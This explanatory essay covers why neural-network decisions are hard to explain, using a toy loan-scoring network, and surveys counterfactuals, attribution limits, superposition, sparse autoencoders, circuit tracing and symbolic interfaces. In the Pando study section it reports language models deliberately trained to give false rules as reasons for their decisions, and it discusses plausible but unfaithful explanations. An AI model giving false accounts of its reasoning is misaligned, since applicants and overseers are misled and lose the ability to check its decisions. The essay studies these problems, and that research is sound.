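# Why the decisions of learned AI models are hard to explain, and whether shared symbols could support human trust

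## What is a black-box model, and what would explain one of its decisions?

A black-box model is a computer model whose decisions people cannot explain in terms they understand, even when every number inside it is available. The usual examples are neural networks, which learn from data instead of following instructions written by a programmer. Lenders, hospitals and courts use models to score people, and people with bad scores often ask why. The field of explainable AI tries to answer that question. Researchers in the field disagree about what would count as an explanation, and some think AI systems will need to share a vocabulary of symbols with people before they can give one.

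*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses "black box" to mean either a function too complicated for any human to comprehend or a function that its owner keeps secret. Publishing a model would end the secrecy but would not make the model any less complicated.

### One refusal, two models

Suppose that a woman applies for a loan. She earns £30,000 a year, owes £18,000 and missed one payment last year. The lender could decide with a short list of rules:

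1. Refuse anyone who missed three or more payments in the past year.
2. Refuse anyone whose debts exceed 40 per cent of income.
3. Approve everyone else.

Her debts come to 60 per cent of her income, so the lender refuses her under rule 2.

The lender could instead use a neural network. A toy version with two internal units can show the arithmetic, though working networks have thousands or many more. Its inputs are her income (3.0) and debts (1.8), both in tens of thousands of pounds, and her number of missed payments (1). Each unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes on the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. The output step combines the two units' results in the same way, but keeps the sum even if it is negative.

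- Unit A: (−0.4 × 3.0) + (1.1 × 1.8) + (0.3 × 1) + 0.2 = 1.28
- Unit B: (0.6 × 3.0) − (0.5 × 1.8) + (0.2 × 1) − 0.4 = 0.70
- Output: (1.5 × 1.28) − (1.0 × 0.70) − 0.5 = 0.72

A standard formula, 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>), converts the 0.72 into a risk score of 0.67, on a scale from 0 to 1. The lender refuses anyone who scores above 0.5.

The eleven weights and constants are the network's parameters, and they stay the same for every applicant. The values 1.28 and 0.70 are activations, numbers the network computes for this applicant alone. Together they form its internal representation of her, which is how it encodes the information it received.

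The lender's engineers set the parameters by training the model rather than choosing them by hand. They start with random parameters and run a training program over records of old loans. For each record, the program computes a score, measures how far it is from the right answer (1 if the borrower defaulted, 0 if not), and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error. After many passes through the records, the errors stop shrinking, and the engineers keep the resulting parameters.

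The rule list, unlike the network, holds its information in symbolic statements. "Debts exceed 40 per cent of income" is either true or false of an applicant, means the same thing wherever it appears, and can be combined with other statements in further rules. Dividing debts by income links the statement to the data, and this link between a symbol and what it applies to is called its grounding. An activation of 1.28 has no such fixed meaning. Unit A rises with debts and missed payments and falls with income, so one might label it "financial strain". A high value in unit B lowers the risk score. That value rises with income and falls with debts, but it also rises with missed payments, so no ordinary word describes it. Units in real networks are hard to label for reasons that go well beyond this two-unit example.

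### What the applicant might be asking

*Explaining Explaining*, by Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues, calls "explanation" a suitcase word, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's term for a word with many different meanings. The applicant's "why?" could be any of at least five different requests.

She might want the steps of the computation. For the network, the three lines of arithmetic above are a complete and correct answer, but they would not help her understand the decision. Such an answer is also inadequate under European law. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit score. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that merely handing over an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation.

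More likely she wants to know which factors mattered. An attribution method gives each input a share of the responsibility for the output. Removing her missed payment lowers the network's score only from 0.67 to 0.62, while raising her income to £45,000 lowers it to 0.25. Income seems to have counted for more, though the shares depend on the alternative values one picks. American law requires something close to this from lenders, the specific and principal reasons for a refusal. The CFPB, the US regulator of consumer finance, has noted that a list of the key factors that lowered the applicant's credit score does not meet that duty, since the reasons must be for the refusal itself.

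She might also ask why the lender approved her sister but not her. Her sister also earns £30,000 and missed a payment, but owes only £10,000. Under either model, the answer is the difference in debt, since both sisters missed a payment. *Explainable AI* (2017) puts such questions in the form "Why P rather than Q?" and points out that they are often easier to answer than a demand for every cause, because the explainer needs to know only the difference between the two cases. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Tim Miller's review of social science research, concludes that people generally explain things this way. They answer a contrast, often an unspoken one, pick out a few causes, and fit the explanation to what the listener seems to believe already. However, *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben, who doubts that all causal explanation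 is contrastive and thinks older theories could handle the contrast anyway.

If she means to apply again, she will care most about what would change the result. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed explaining a decision with a counterfactual, a statement of what would have had to be different for the decision to change. Their example is a loan refused at an income of £30,000 that the lender would have granted at £45,000. The rule list above gives the same result, since £18,000 is 40 per cent of £45,000. The network would have approved her loan at an income of only £36,000, or at her present income with debts of £14,600. Anyone who can run the network can find these figures by trying different inputs, without examining its activations. Wachter and colleagues look for the smallest change that would alter the decision,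 but add that several different counterfactuals may help her more than the nearest one, because some facts are easier to change than others. The European court also thought that a suitable explanation could be to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result.

None of this shows whether the refusal was justified. A counterfactual describes what the decision depended on, and that dependence may be foolish. Wachter and colleagues note that somebody could believe a person is more trustworthy for being a Capricorn, and "if she were not a Capricorn, he would not trust her" would then correctly describe that belief. Rudin similarly distinguishes explaining how a model works from explaining how the world works. To justify rule 2, the lender would have to show that people with such debts default more often, and that refusing them is lawful and fair. Inspecting the model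 alone cannot establish this, but it can show the applicant which ground she has to contest.

### One decision or the whole model

All five requests concern a single refusal, but an auditor would want to know how the model treats applicants in general. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) distinguishes this global understanding from the local explanation of one prediction. A person can have a local explanation without global understanding. For example, the applicant may learn that £36,000 would have been enough in her case but not know how the network treats self-employed applicants.

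Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, divides global understanding, which he calls transparency, into three properties. A model is simulatable if a person can grasp the whole model and work through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. The third property, algorithmic transparency, applies to the training procedure, for example when we can prove that it will reach a unique solution. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts its models by these properties.

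The toy network is simulatable but not decomposable, because anyone with a pocket calculator can simulate it, yet unit B has no intuitive meaning. A list of ten thousand rules would be decomposable, but no one could simulate it. Lipton therefore denies that rule lists, decision trees or linear models are inherently interpretable, since a big enough one may be less transparent than a compact neural network. The lender's three rules are easy to understand partly because they use familiar concepts and partly because there are only three.

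When a model lacks transparency, researchers use post-hoc explanation, which means constructing an explanation for a model that nobody built to be understood. The explanation might be a sentence, a picture or a set of similar past cases. Lipton observes that people explain themselves in much the same way. A loan officer who turns someone down can give reasons afterwards, but those reasons are unlikely to describe the mechanism in the officer's brain.

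### Faithful and plausible explanations

If the lender's letter gave the missed payment as the reason for the decision, that explanation would be false, because a single missed payment triggers no rule in the list. The applicant might well believe it anyway, since lenders do dislike missed payments.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing and faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind the model's output. The letter is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that this combination may be the worst of all. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. The judge can't detect the error by reading carefully. People who understood the model well enough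 to check the explanation would not have needed it, so human opinion of an explanation measures only its plausibility.

Post-hoc methods are especially prone to this problem. One common method is to train a second, simpler model to imitate the first and use the imitation as the explanation. Rudin argues that the imitation can never be perfectly faithful, because if it were, the original would be unnecessary. If the imitation agrees with the original in nine cases out of ten, it is wrong in the other one, and the applicant cannot tell whether that case is hers. Even an imitation that agrees closely with the original may give the wrong reason for a decision. For example, if people in the applicant's postcode tend to have heavy debts, a rule about postcodes might reproduce most of the network's refusals, although the network never receives a postcode. Rudin makes the same point about race in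 predictions of reoffending, where this confusion has much worse consequences.

She proposes building models that people can understand from the start, so that the model serves as its own explanation. This plainly works for the three rules. Jacovi and Goldberg caution that "inherently interpretable" is a claim to be verified for each kind of model, with the same tests as for post-hoc methods. They also think strict faithfulness is too much to ask, because an explanation simplifies and so will be wrong on some inputs. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which model and on which inputs, and whether that is enough for the purpose. This seems right for a large network, but it gives the applicant, who had hoped for a reason, only a probability that the explanation is correct.

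### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trustworthiness is a property of the system, while trust is an attitude that users have to adopt, and *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) stresses that the two do not automatically match. Writers on explainable AI often say that explanations will increase trust, but that is an odd goal if the model is bad.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) defines trust more exactly. Trust requires that something be at stake. The loan officer risks a default, and the applicant risks being refused a loan she deserved. Trust is also specific to something the system is expected to do, which the paper calls a contract. The officer may trust the model to predict defaults but not to treat ethnic groups alike. A model is trustworthy for a given contract if it is able to keep it, and trust is warranted only if that ability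 is what causes the trust. The test is to imagine changing the model. If the officer trusts it because of its attractive display, the trust would remain even if the predictions got worse, so it was unwarranted even if the model happened to be good. People misuse a system when they trust it too much, and leave a good one unused when they trust it too little.

The lender ultimately needs its officers to act with appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. To do this, an officer has to know which recommendations to doubt, so a general trust that matches the model's average accuracy is not enough. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues imagine a model that performs no better than chance overall but does better for some groups of people than for others. If an explanation reveals this pattern, the model becomes useful for the applicants it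 judges well.

However, an explanation can help users judge when to rely on a system without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg invent a system that highlights words in a text as the supposed grounds for its output. It highlights random meaningful words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong. Users soon do better because silly-looking explanations accompany the errors, but they learn nothing true about how the system decides. That might satisfy a loan officer, but not an applicant who wants grounds she can contest.

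### Tacit and explicit knowledge

People also make good decisions on grounds they cannot state. In *Tacit Knowing*, the chemist and philosopher Polanyi (1962) wrote, "There are things that we know but cannot tell," and he called such knowledge tacit. A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to say how, and may be wrong about how she does it. We recognize a friend's face at a glance, though any description we could give would fit millions of other people. Explicit knowledge is knowledge that people can put into statements, such as a rule about debts and income.

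Some tacit knowledge can be made explicit. Polanyi accepted that motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, and that this helps in training. But he thought such analysis was always incomplete, because a learner who has mastered the separate acts must still discover the knack of combining them. He also argued that explicit statements depend on tacit understanding, because someone has to grasp what the words apply to. For example, a clerk must be able to recognise a missed payment to apply the phrase "missed a payment".

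Kambhampati (2021), writing in *Communications of the ACM*, applied the distinction to AI. Early systems handled tasks for which people had explicit knowledge, such as chess, and did badly at seeing and hearing, where nobody could write the rules down. Learning from examples removed the need for written rules. Developers then began to use it widely, including in fields such as lending, which people had designed and already had explicit rules for. The network's eleven parameters may capture something true about who repays, but not as an explicit rule, much as a cyclist's habits capture something true about balance.

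People don't mind that a cyclist can't explain exactly how they keep their balance. Nirenburg and colleagues say it would be just as pointless to ask a robot exactly how it stays balanced on uneven ground. An explanation matters more when a loan is refused, because the applicant can use the reasons.

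## Why is it hard to say how a neural network reached a decision?

Anyone with access to the lender's toy network can print every number in it, and with a network this small they can even turn the numbers into a formula. Both units gave positive sums for the applicant, so the step that replaces negative sums with zero made no difference to her. The three lines of arithmetic then combine into one:

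0.2 − (1.2 × income) + (2.15 × debts) + (0.25 × missed payments)

With her figures, this comes to 0.72, as before. It looks like an explanation because debts raise her risk score, income lowers it, and a missed payment raises it a little.

But the formula holds only for applicants who leave both units positive. Consider a man who earns £60,000, owes £5,000 and missed one payment. Unit A's sum is negative for him, so the unit passes on zero and the formula changes:

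−0.1 − (0.6 × income) + (0.5 × debts) − (0.2 × missed payments)

For him, another missed payment would lower the risk score. Nobody at the lender chose this. People specify how a model learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks.

The toy network has four such formulas, one for each combination of zero and positive outputs from its units. With the same three inputs, a layer of 1,000 units could have as many as 167 million. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, describes the result as a surface stitched together from flat pieces during training. Freeborn argues that networks can still capture real regularities, but as many locally reliable fragments instead of a few general principles, and in terms that do not match the natural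 variables of the subject. This is a philosopher's hypothesis, illustrated with four worked cases, but the loan network fits it well. We can learn nothing about the man's formula from the applicant's. A second training run might also produce an equally accurate network with different formulas that would refuse different people.

A short explanation of a neural network has to group its many parts under a few meaningful concepts. The activations are the obvious place to look for these concepts.

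### Three concepts in two units

Unit B in the toy network responded to a combination of income, debts and missed payments that no ordinary word describes. Real networks often spread each concept over many units and use each unit for many concepts. Researchers call this a distributed representation, and Barez and colleagues trace the idea to work by Geoffrey Hinton in 1986. Distribution alone does little to obscure the concepts. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two concepts whose directions are at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the units. Each unit responds to both concepts, yet anyone who knows the two directions can read each concept exactly.

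A neural network is harder to interpret when it represents more concepts than it has dimensions (here, units). Researchers call this superposition. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a report on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, describes it as a type of distributed representation.

Shi and colleagues work through a case with three concepts and two units. Suppose the concepts are heavy debts, unsteady work and a short credit history. Each has a direction, which is the pair of activations it produces at full strength, and the directions are 120 degrees apart:

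- Heavy debts: (1, 0)
- Unsteady work: (−0.5, 0.87)
- Short credit history: (−0.5, −0.87)

If an applicant has more than one of these problems, we add the pairs together. To read a concept back, we multiply each of the two activations by the corresponding number in the concept's direction, add the products, and replace a negative result with zero.

| Concepts present | Activations | Readings for debts, work, history | After negatives become zero |
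|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy debts | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Heavy debts and unsteady work | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| None | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one concept is present, the readings are exactly right, so two units can hold three concepts. When two are present, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. An analyst who checked only the debt reading could not tell an applicant with heavy debts and unsteady work from one with steady work and half as serious a debt problem, because both would read 0.5. No method can distinguish an applicant with all three problems from one with none, because their activations are identical. The individual units are also hard to label. The first, for example, rises with heavy debts and falls with either of the other two problems.

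Networks learn such an awkward code because rare concepts seldom occur together. In a still simpler case from Shi and colleagues, two concepts share a single unit and push it in opposite directions. If each concept is present in one case out of 20, independently of the other, both are present in only one case out of 400, and the reading is wrong only in those cases. A network that used the unit for only one concept would miss the other in one case out of 20.

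Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can lead a network to represent more features than it has dimensions. They trained small networks to represent five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the networks kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, they kept four, in opposite pairs, and at 90 per cent they kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Larger networks have room for far more features, because the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

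Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how far their findings applied to real networks. Their toy features were also unrelated to each other, unlike most concepts. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports experiments with words from internet text, which tend to occur together, and finds that overlapping directions can then help. The networks arranged words that often appear together so that they reinforced each other's readings. Heavy debts and unsteady work probably go together too, so a trained network might place them closer than 120 degrees apart. That would make the readings more reliable but the units no easier to label.

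### Dividing responsibility among the inputs

Attribution methods don't need to label units, because they divide responsibility among the inputs, which already have names. The best-known shares, called Shapley values, come from game theory. To compute them, we start from an application without faults, add the applicant's faults one at a time in every possible order, and average the difference each fault makes.

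Suppose that the applicant has two faults, heavy debts and a missed payment. One lender refuses people only if they have both faults (AND), and another refuses people who have either (OR). Counting a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0, the faults add the following amounts:

| Order in which we add the faults | AND: debts, missed payment | OR: debts, missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Debts first | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
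| Missed payment first | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Both lenders would tell her that each fault was half responsible. But if she then paid off her debts, the first lender would approve her and the second would refuse her again. The two faults play the same role in each rule, so any method that treats them alike and makes the shares add up to 1 must give each 0.5 for both lenders.

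*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on methods that explain an output by giving each input a share of the credit for it. If a model can be about as flexible as an ordinary neural network, these shares may be no better than random guessing at showing how the output would respond to a change in an input. The theorem covers methods with two properties. The shares must add up to the difference between this output and the average output for some baseline, such as other applicants. And if a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input must get the share it would get alone. SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, and Integrated Gradients both have these properties.

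An input's share of a score doesn't show how changing that input would affect the score, even when the model has only one input. If a model scores risk from income alone, and an applicant scores 0.67 while other people average 0.47, income's share of her score must be the difference, 0.20. That share depends only on her present score and the scores of people who may be nothing like her, so it is the same whether a small pay rise would lower her score or raise it.

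This result concerns the worst case, which might not arise in trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used the shares to predict whether increasing an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as each input changes, is a simpler method and sometimes did much better on tables. For our applicant, the gradient before the final conversion consists of the three coefficients in her formula (−1.2, 2.15 and 0.25), and it is exact until a change moves her into another piece. On images, every method did about as badly as guessing.

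They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. In one of their examples, the question is whether a 5 per cent change in any of ten inputs moves the output by more than 1 per cent. If the output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs detect over 90 per cent of such cases with no false alarms. That many runs is practical for a loan model. Like the search for counterfactuals that Wachter and colleagues proposed, this method shows what the output depends on but not what happens between input and output.

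A saliency map is an attribution for a picture, highlighting the pixels that supposedly mattered to the network's decision. In 2018, researchers often judged these maps by whether they looked sensible. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests that do not depend on appearance. The first replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, and checked whether the map changed. The second compared maps from a properly trained network with maps from one trained on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise.

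A map that explains the network ought to change a great deal in both tests. The maps from plain gradients did, but those from a method called Guided Backpropagation stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomised. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using any trained model. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. After much of the network was randomised, a bird was still visible in its map, but the signs of the attributions, which show whether each part of the image counts for or against the answer, were scrambled. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) later found that every method it tested that leaves gradients unmodified responds to random parameters. Guided Backpropagation modifies them by discarding negative values on the way back through the network. Passing these tests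 is only a minimum, since SHAP and Integrated Gradients depend on the model and still failed to predict its behaviour in the experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues.

### Recovering concepts from the activations

Other researchers have tried to undo superposition in the activations. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of the first. It converts each set of activations into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, nearly all of which are zero. It then approximates the original activations by adding up one direction for each active latent. Training penalises errors in this approximation and the use of many latents at once. Given enough pairs of activations from the three-concept example, an ideal autoencoder would learn three latents with the right three directions. Researchers would then name each latent by looking at which applicants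 activated it.

The method finds latents that people can name, and it works on large models. The largest autoencoder in *Scaling Monosemanticity* had 34 million latents, though only about 12 million of them became active. Shi and colleagues note that the paper's autoencoders accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the model's activations. It is harder to tell whether the latents are the network's own concepts, because nobody has a list of those concepts to check against.

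Korznikov and colleagues (2026) therefore made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. Shi and colleagues report that two common autoencoder designs accounted for about 67 per cent of the variation but came close to only three of the 3,200 directions. Another design recovered 99.9 per cent of the directions in the same setting. So autoencoders can find the right directions, but a good reconstruction doesn't show that they have.

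Sensible-looking labels are weak evidence too. In a 2021 experiment that Shi and colleagues describe, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed people sets of sentences that strongly activated one unit of a language model. People found a common pattern in 80 per cent of these sets. They also found one in 82 per cent of the sets chosen using random directions, but in only 14 per cent of the sets of sentences picked at random. Korznikov and colleagues found something similar with automatic scoring. They froze parts of an autoencoder at random values, trained the rest, and tested how well a language model could predict the activity of each latent (a unit inside the autoencoder) from a description. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 and fully trained ones 0.90. However, Makelov and colleagues (2025) found that random directions did much worse than learned ones when researchers used latents to control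 which person's name a model put at the end of a sentence.

Even a good label can mislead. Chanin and colleagues (2025) found a latent in Google's small model Gemma 2 that was active for words beginning with S but not for "short", which activated a separate latent instead. This happens because training penalises active latents, and activating only the specific latent incurs a smaller penalty than activating both it and the general one. Someone who relied on the first latent to detect words beginning with S would miss "short" without knowing it. In a lending model, the equivalent would be a latent for missed payments that did not activate for one kind of borrower.

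The share of variation that an autoencoder captures may also be the wrong thing to measure. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) isolated a component that made up only 6 to 7 per cent of the variation in a language model's representation of a concept. When they swapped that component for the matching one from a second concept, the second concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the rest of the representation had this effect in only 5 per cent. The size of the variation an autoencoder misses, even if it is a third of the total, therefore doesn't show how much the missing part matters.

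### Tracing the steps between concepts

Even a perfect list of the concepts present in a network would not show how it got from one to the next. Researchers use circuit tracing to look for these steps. They train stand-ins with sparse, nameable latents to produce the same results as some of the network's calculations, and replace those calculations with the stand-ins. For a given prompt, they draw a graph of how much each latent contributed to later latents and to the answer. Whatever the stand-ins fail to reproduce goes into the graph as an "error node".

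The error nodes make the graph's output match the original model's exactly, so the match is no evidence that the explanation is complete. A better measure is the share of the influence on the answer that does not pass through these nodes. In an 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) raised this share to 61 per cent, from 37 per cent with an earlier kind of stand-in. The other 39 per cent ran through parts that nobody had interpreted. The graphs also do not explain why the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information from one word to another, moved the information it did. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) applied the technique to Claude 3.5 Haiku and judged that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

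More recent work breaks down a model's parameters instead of its activations. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) divided a language model with about 67 million parameters into simple components, only a few of which should matter for any one input. They found roughly 6,500 to 7,000 components in use however many they allowed for, whereas in circuit tracing the number of latents in use grew with the number available. This suggests that the components reflect something about the model and not just the settings of the method. But an automated search still found combinations of supposedly unimportant components that drastically changed the model's output when removed. The model is also tiny by current standards.

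Barez and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models can do and what we understand about how they do it, and they warn that it may widen as models grow. The figures above show that researchers can explain parts of some computations, but not whether an auditor could learn anything from these partial explanations that she could not learn by questioning the model.

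### Does looking inside beat asking?

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested this with models whose rules they knew. They trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions about buying a car, choosing a film or breaking a safety policy. Every case had ten labelled fields, such as price or colour. Each copy learned a randomly generated decision tree that used one to four of the fields, and the researchers kept only copies that followed their tree at least 95 per cent of the time.

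One third of the copies learned to give their true rule as the reason for a decision. Another third learned to give a false rule, based on fields that had no effect on the decision. The rest were not trained to explain their decisions.

The researchers then gave a language model, the evaluator, ten of a copy's decisions. The evaluator guessed the rule and used the guess to predict 90 more. In some runs, the researchers also gave it the output of one interpretability tool for the same ten cases. In others, they gave it the copy's stated reasons, which they obtained by giving the copy its decision followed by "because" and letting it continue. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, with a margin of about two points either way.

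| What the evaluator had | No training in explanation | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Plus the copy's stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Plus gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Plus relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plus sparse autoencoder latents | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Plus circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

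Asking the model was the best method when it explained itself truthfully. When it did not, gradients raised the evaluator's score by a few points, and relevance patching, a refinement of gradients, raised it somewhat more. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable improvement, even though the copies contained a definite rule and the fields had plain English names.

The gradient methods were better at finding the right fields than at finding the whole rule. On a score that rewarded correct fields and penalised wrongly included ones, the evaluator got 78.4 per cent using relevance patching on copies not trained in explanation, and 61.6 per cent using the ten decisions alone. Many of the remaining errors were in the exact thresholds. With four-field rules, no method exceeded about 61 per cent accuracy, and guessing would give about 50 per cent.

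Zhong and colleagues also examined why most tools failed. Relevance patching's scores depended largely on whether a field was part of the rule. Most other tools' scores depended more on which field it was, and scores from autoencoder latents were no better than chance at separating fields that mattered from fields that did not. A tool might correctly show that the model was representing the car's colour, but the auditor needed to know whether colour affected the decision.

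The table leaves out a result that makes the benefit of internal access look even smaller. A simple program given only the ten decisions and the fact that the rule was a decision tree scored between 76.3 and 78.5 per cent. Knowing the rule's form therefore helped nearly as much as the best internal tool, although an auditor of a real model does not have this knowledge.

The test may understate or overstate how well the tools work in practice. The model had only two billion parameters and the rules were artificial, so the tools might do better on behaviour that a model picked up in ordinary training. The evaluator may also have made poor use of the tools' output, although the researchers' direct check of the scores suggests that the information was mostly missing. But real audits may be harder than the test, because auditors seldom have a short rule over ten labelled fields to look for. The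 researchers also set an AI agent to improve the tools. After 78 experiments over about 25 hours, it had raised relevance patching's score by one or two points and found no new source of information.

### Simple patterns in complicated networks

Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) are much more hopeful. In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, they argue that a modest number of symbolic patterns can describe how a network reaches its output, and that these patterns belong to the network as a whole rather than to particular units.

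Their method divides an input into about ten parts, such as phrases in a sentence or patches of an image, and hides the parts in every possible combination, which makes 1,024 versions of an input with ten parts. They record the network's output for each version and fit two kinds of pattern to the results. An AND pattern adds a fixed amount to the output when all of its parts are visible, and an OR pattern does so when at least one is. In the loan example, this distinguishes the two lenders' refusals, which looked alike under Shapley values. The first lender's refusal is a single AND pattern, and the second lender's is a single OR pattern.

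Zhang and colleagues applied this to image classifiers, language models with up to 14 billion parameters, and a network that recognises three-dimensional shapes. An average of 10.2 to 79.1 patterns per input had a noticeable effect, depending on the model. The 100 strongest patterns accounted for 99.7 per cent of the variation in the outputs.

The close match is not very surprising, because ten parts allow 2,048 possible patterns, each with an adjustable weight, to fit only 1,024 outputs. Some set of weights therefore fits any network perfectly, even an untrained one. The more important finding is that so few patterns are enough, but the fitting procedure also favours this, since it minimises the total weight while keeping every error within a tolerance.

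Zhang and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why few patterns should suffice. Their argument requires the network's output to rise smoothly, on average, as more parts become visible. Their limit on the number of patterns also depends on how far positive and negative patterns cancel out, which they measured but did not derive. These conditions concern only the outputs, and they stress that the argument does not depend on how the network is built. This makes the argument general but weakens the case that the network itself uses symbols, because any system that grows steadily more confident as it gets more evidence could meet the conditions, whether or not it contains anything like a rule.

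Many of the patterns recur, which is better evidence that they are not just an effect of the fitting. In a network that detects glasses in photographs of faces, a list of 100 common patterns covered 83.0 per cent of the noticeable patterns in an average photograph. The researchers also trained two networks on separate halves of a dataset and checked which patterns appeared in both. For patterns with a single part, over 70 per cent of the effect was common to both networks, but for patterns with six parts this fell to about a third. The single-part patterns were therefore the most dependable, but they contain the least logic because they don't combine anything.

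The patterns are also symbolic partly because people supplied the symbols. For language models, the researchers picked out meaningful phrases by hand, and for faces they marked the nose, the two eyes and six other parts. They acknowledge that the patterns are not fully equivalent to what the network computes, that other descriptions are possible, and that the "phrases" a network learns may differ from human intuition. Lipton's test of simulatability also requires that a person be able to work through the explanation, which would be hard with a list of 79 overlapping patterns.

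The patterns could show whether our applicant's refusal required both faults or only one, which would be more informative than two equal shares. But she could not learn from them that an income of £36,000 would have been enough, because the method compares versions of her application with her income visible or hidden, not versions with a higher income.

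## Why might people and AI systems need a shared symbolic vocabulary?

Zhang and colleagues could describe networks in symbolic patterns partly because people had first marked out the phrases and facial features. Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021), in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, argue that AI systems in general will need symbols that come from people. A lingua franca is a language that speakers of different native languages use with each other. The argument runs roughly as follows:

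1. AI systems that learn their own representations often outperform systems that use representations people designed, but people cannot understand what they learn.
2. People will want to advise such systems and get explanations from them. In tasks that people designed, they will want to do both in explicit terms.
3. There are three ways to communicate. People could learn the system's representations, both sides could exchange raw data such as images and recorded movements, or both could use symbols that people already understand.
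4. Learning the system's representations would serve people badly.
5. Exchanging only raw data would overload people in complicated tasks.
6. AI systems should therefore include a symbolic interface.

Kambhampati and colleagues propose using symbols alongside images, videos and demonstrations. They leave open whether the system reasons in symbols. The lender's network could still compute with activations, as long as something translated between these and statements such as "missed a payment". Kambhampati and colleagues compare symbols to emotions, which may not be essential to intelligence but which people cannot switch off. Symbols that a system invents to make its own reasoning more efficient would not be enough, because there is little reason to expect them to match ours.

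### The case for telling machines what we know

The premise about advice comes from "Polanyi's Revenge", Kambhampati's article in *Communications of the ACM* earlier the same year. It compares AI systems that learn everything from examples to a new employee who refuses to be told the company's standard procedures and insists on learning them by watching. The employee might notice things about the company that the procedures leave out, but would waste a lot of time. Kambhampati had heard that some companies do something similar with AI, turning their written procedures into training data so that a network can learn the procedures from it.

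The article also mentions that surgical ink beside harmless moles easily misled a commercially approved system for detecting melanoma. A dermatologist could warn against this mistake in one sentence, but the warning would be useless unless the system could connect the words "surgical ink" to something in the picture.

Defenders of pure learning reply that human brains are also neural networks and still developed language, so learned systems may develop it on their own. Kambhampati answered in 2021 that they were still far from doing so. That answer is now outdated, because language models take advice and give reasons in ordinary English, though it is unclear whether those reasons reflect how the models reach their decisions.

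### Are the alternatives so bad?

The case against having people learn the machine's representations rests on little more than a remark that this would be a poor way to design our future. That is a judgement about who should adapt to whom, and most loan applicants would surely agree with it, though specialists might not. Kambhampati and colleagues themselves expect that very capable systems will sometimes have to teach people new concepts because the existing ones are not enough.

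The claim that raw data overloads people is easier to test. AI systems are often taught what people want by showing people pairs of short clips of the system's behaviour and asking which they prefer. Someone who wants a robot to move more softly can only keep choosing the softer clip. *Relative Behavioral Attributes* (2022) describes a method that lets people ask for more or less of a named quality, such as softness or speed. In four tasks with nine such qualities, users could get the behaviour they wanted after giving feedback about ten times, less than a tenth of what comparing clips required. However, this count leaves out the raw data, clips arranged in order, that the system first needed to learn what words like "softness" meant.

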